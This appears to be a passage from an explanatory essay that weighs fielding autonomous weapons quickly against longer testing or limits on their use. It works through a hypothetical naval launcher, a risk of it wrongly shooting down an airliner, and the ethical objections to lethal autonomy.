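Hegseth argues for speed, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The Straits Times' report of his speech, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, adds an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Most of those drones are not autonomous weapons, but the figure shows the threat to troops who lack a good defence against drones.

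Suppose the fleet would go without the launcher during ten more months of testing, and the launcher would have saved 12 sailors in that time. Suppose too that a wrongful shot would bring down an airliner with 200 people on board. Fielding the launcher now would lead to fewer deaths on average if the chance of such a shot in those ten months is below 12/200, or 6%. At the earlier rate of one wrongful shot in 200,000 patrols, the chance over 1,000 patrols is 0.5%, so the navy should field the launcher.

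If an enemy tries the trick with the airliner once, the chance rises to about 5.5%, which is still just low enough to justify fielding the launcher now. If he tries it twice, the chance rises to about 10%, and waiting looks better. But waiting helps only if the testers would use the ten months to find the trick. If they spent the time on more random trials, the sailors would die during the delay and the launcher would be no safer. The strongest argument for fielding now is therefore that some tests cannot change the decision and so aren't worth waiting for.

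The calculation counts every death equally, and some people will object that sailors accepted a risk that airline passengers did not. It also leaves out the possibility of a war over the airliner.

Learning from a weapon in use works only if users report mistakes and engineers fix them before many people die. The case for fielding quickly would fail if units usually discovered serious faults through wrongful engagements instead of near misses, or if enemies found new weaknesses faster than the armed forces could send out fixes. It would also fail for any particular weapon that killed more friendly troops and civilians than it saved.

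### Restricting use

Others want rules on where, when and against which targets armed forces may use autonomous weapons, however well the weapons do in tests, because a limit can also protect against attacks that testers missed. If the navy allows the launcher to fire only in open water with no civilian aircraft within 50 kilometres, the trick with the airliner cannot work as long as the limit holds, even if nobody had thought of it.

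A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would spare testers from having to prove that software can tell civilians from fighters. Such limits also remain useful after a software update, unlike many test results.

Better testing addresses only part of the case for restricting autonomous weapons, because many supporters of restriction also have ethical objections. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want international regulation or a ban because of ethical concerns. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person will not change their mind when the machine's error rate falls.

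The claim that testing can't settle whether to field a weapon could turn out to be wrong. If testers published predictions of how often a weapon would fail in a theatre where it had never been used, against a red team they had never met, and such predictions held for ten different weapons, the claim would be hard to defend, at least for weapons of that kind. Restrictions could also cause more deaths than they prevented. If a launcher has to hold fire whenever an airliner is within 50 kilometres, an enemy can attack each time one passes, and the navy would have to compare the sailors killed in those attacks with the passengers the rule protected.
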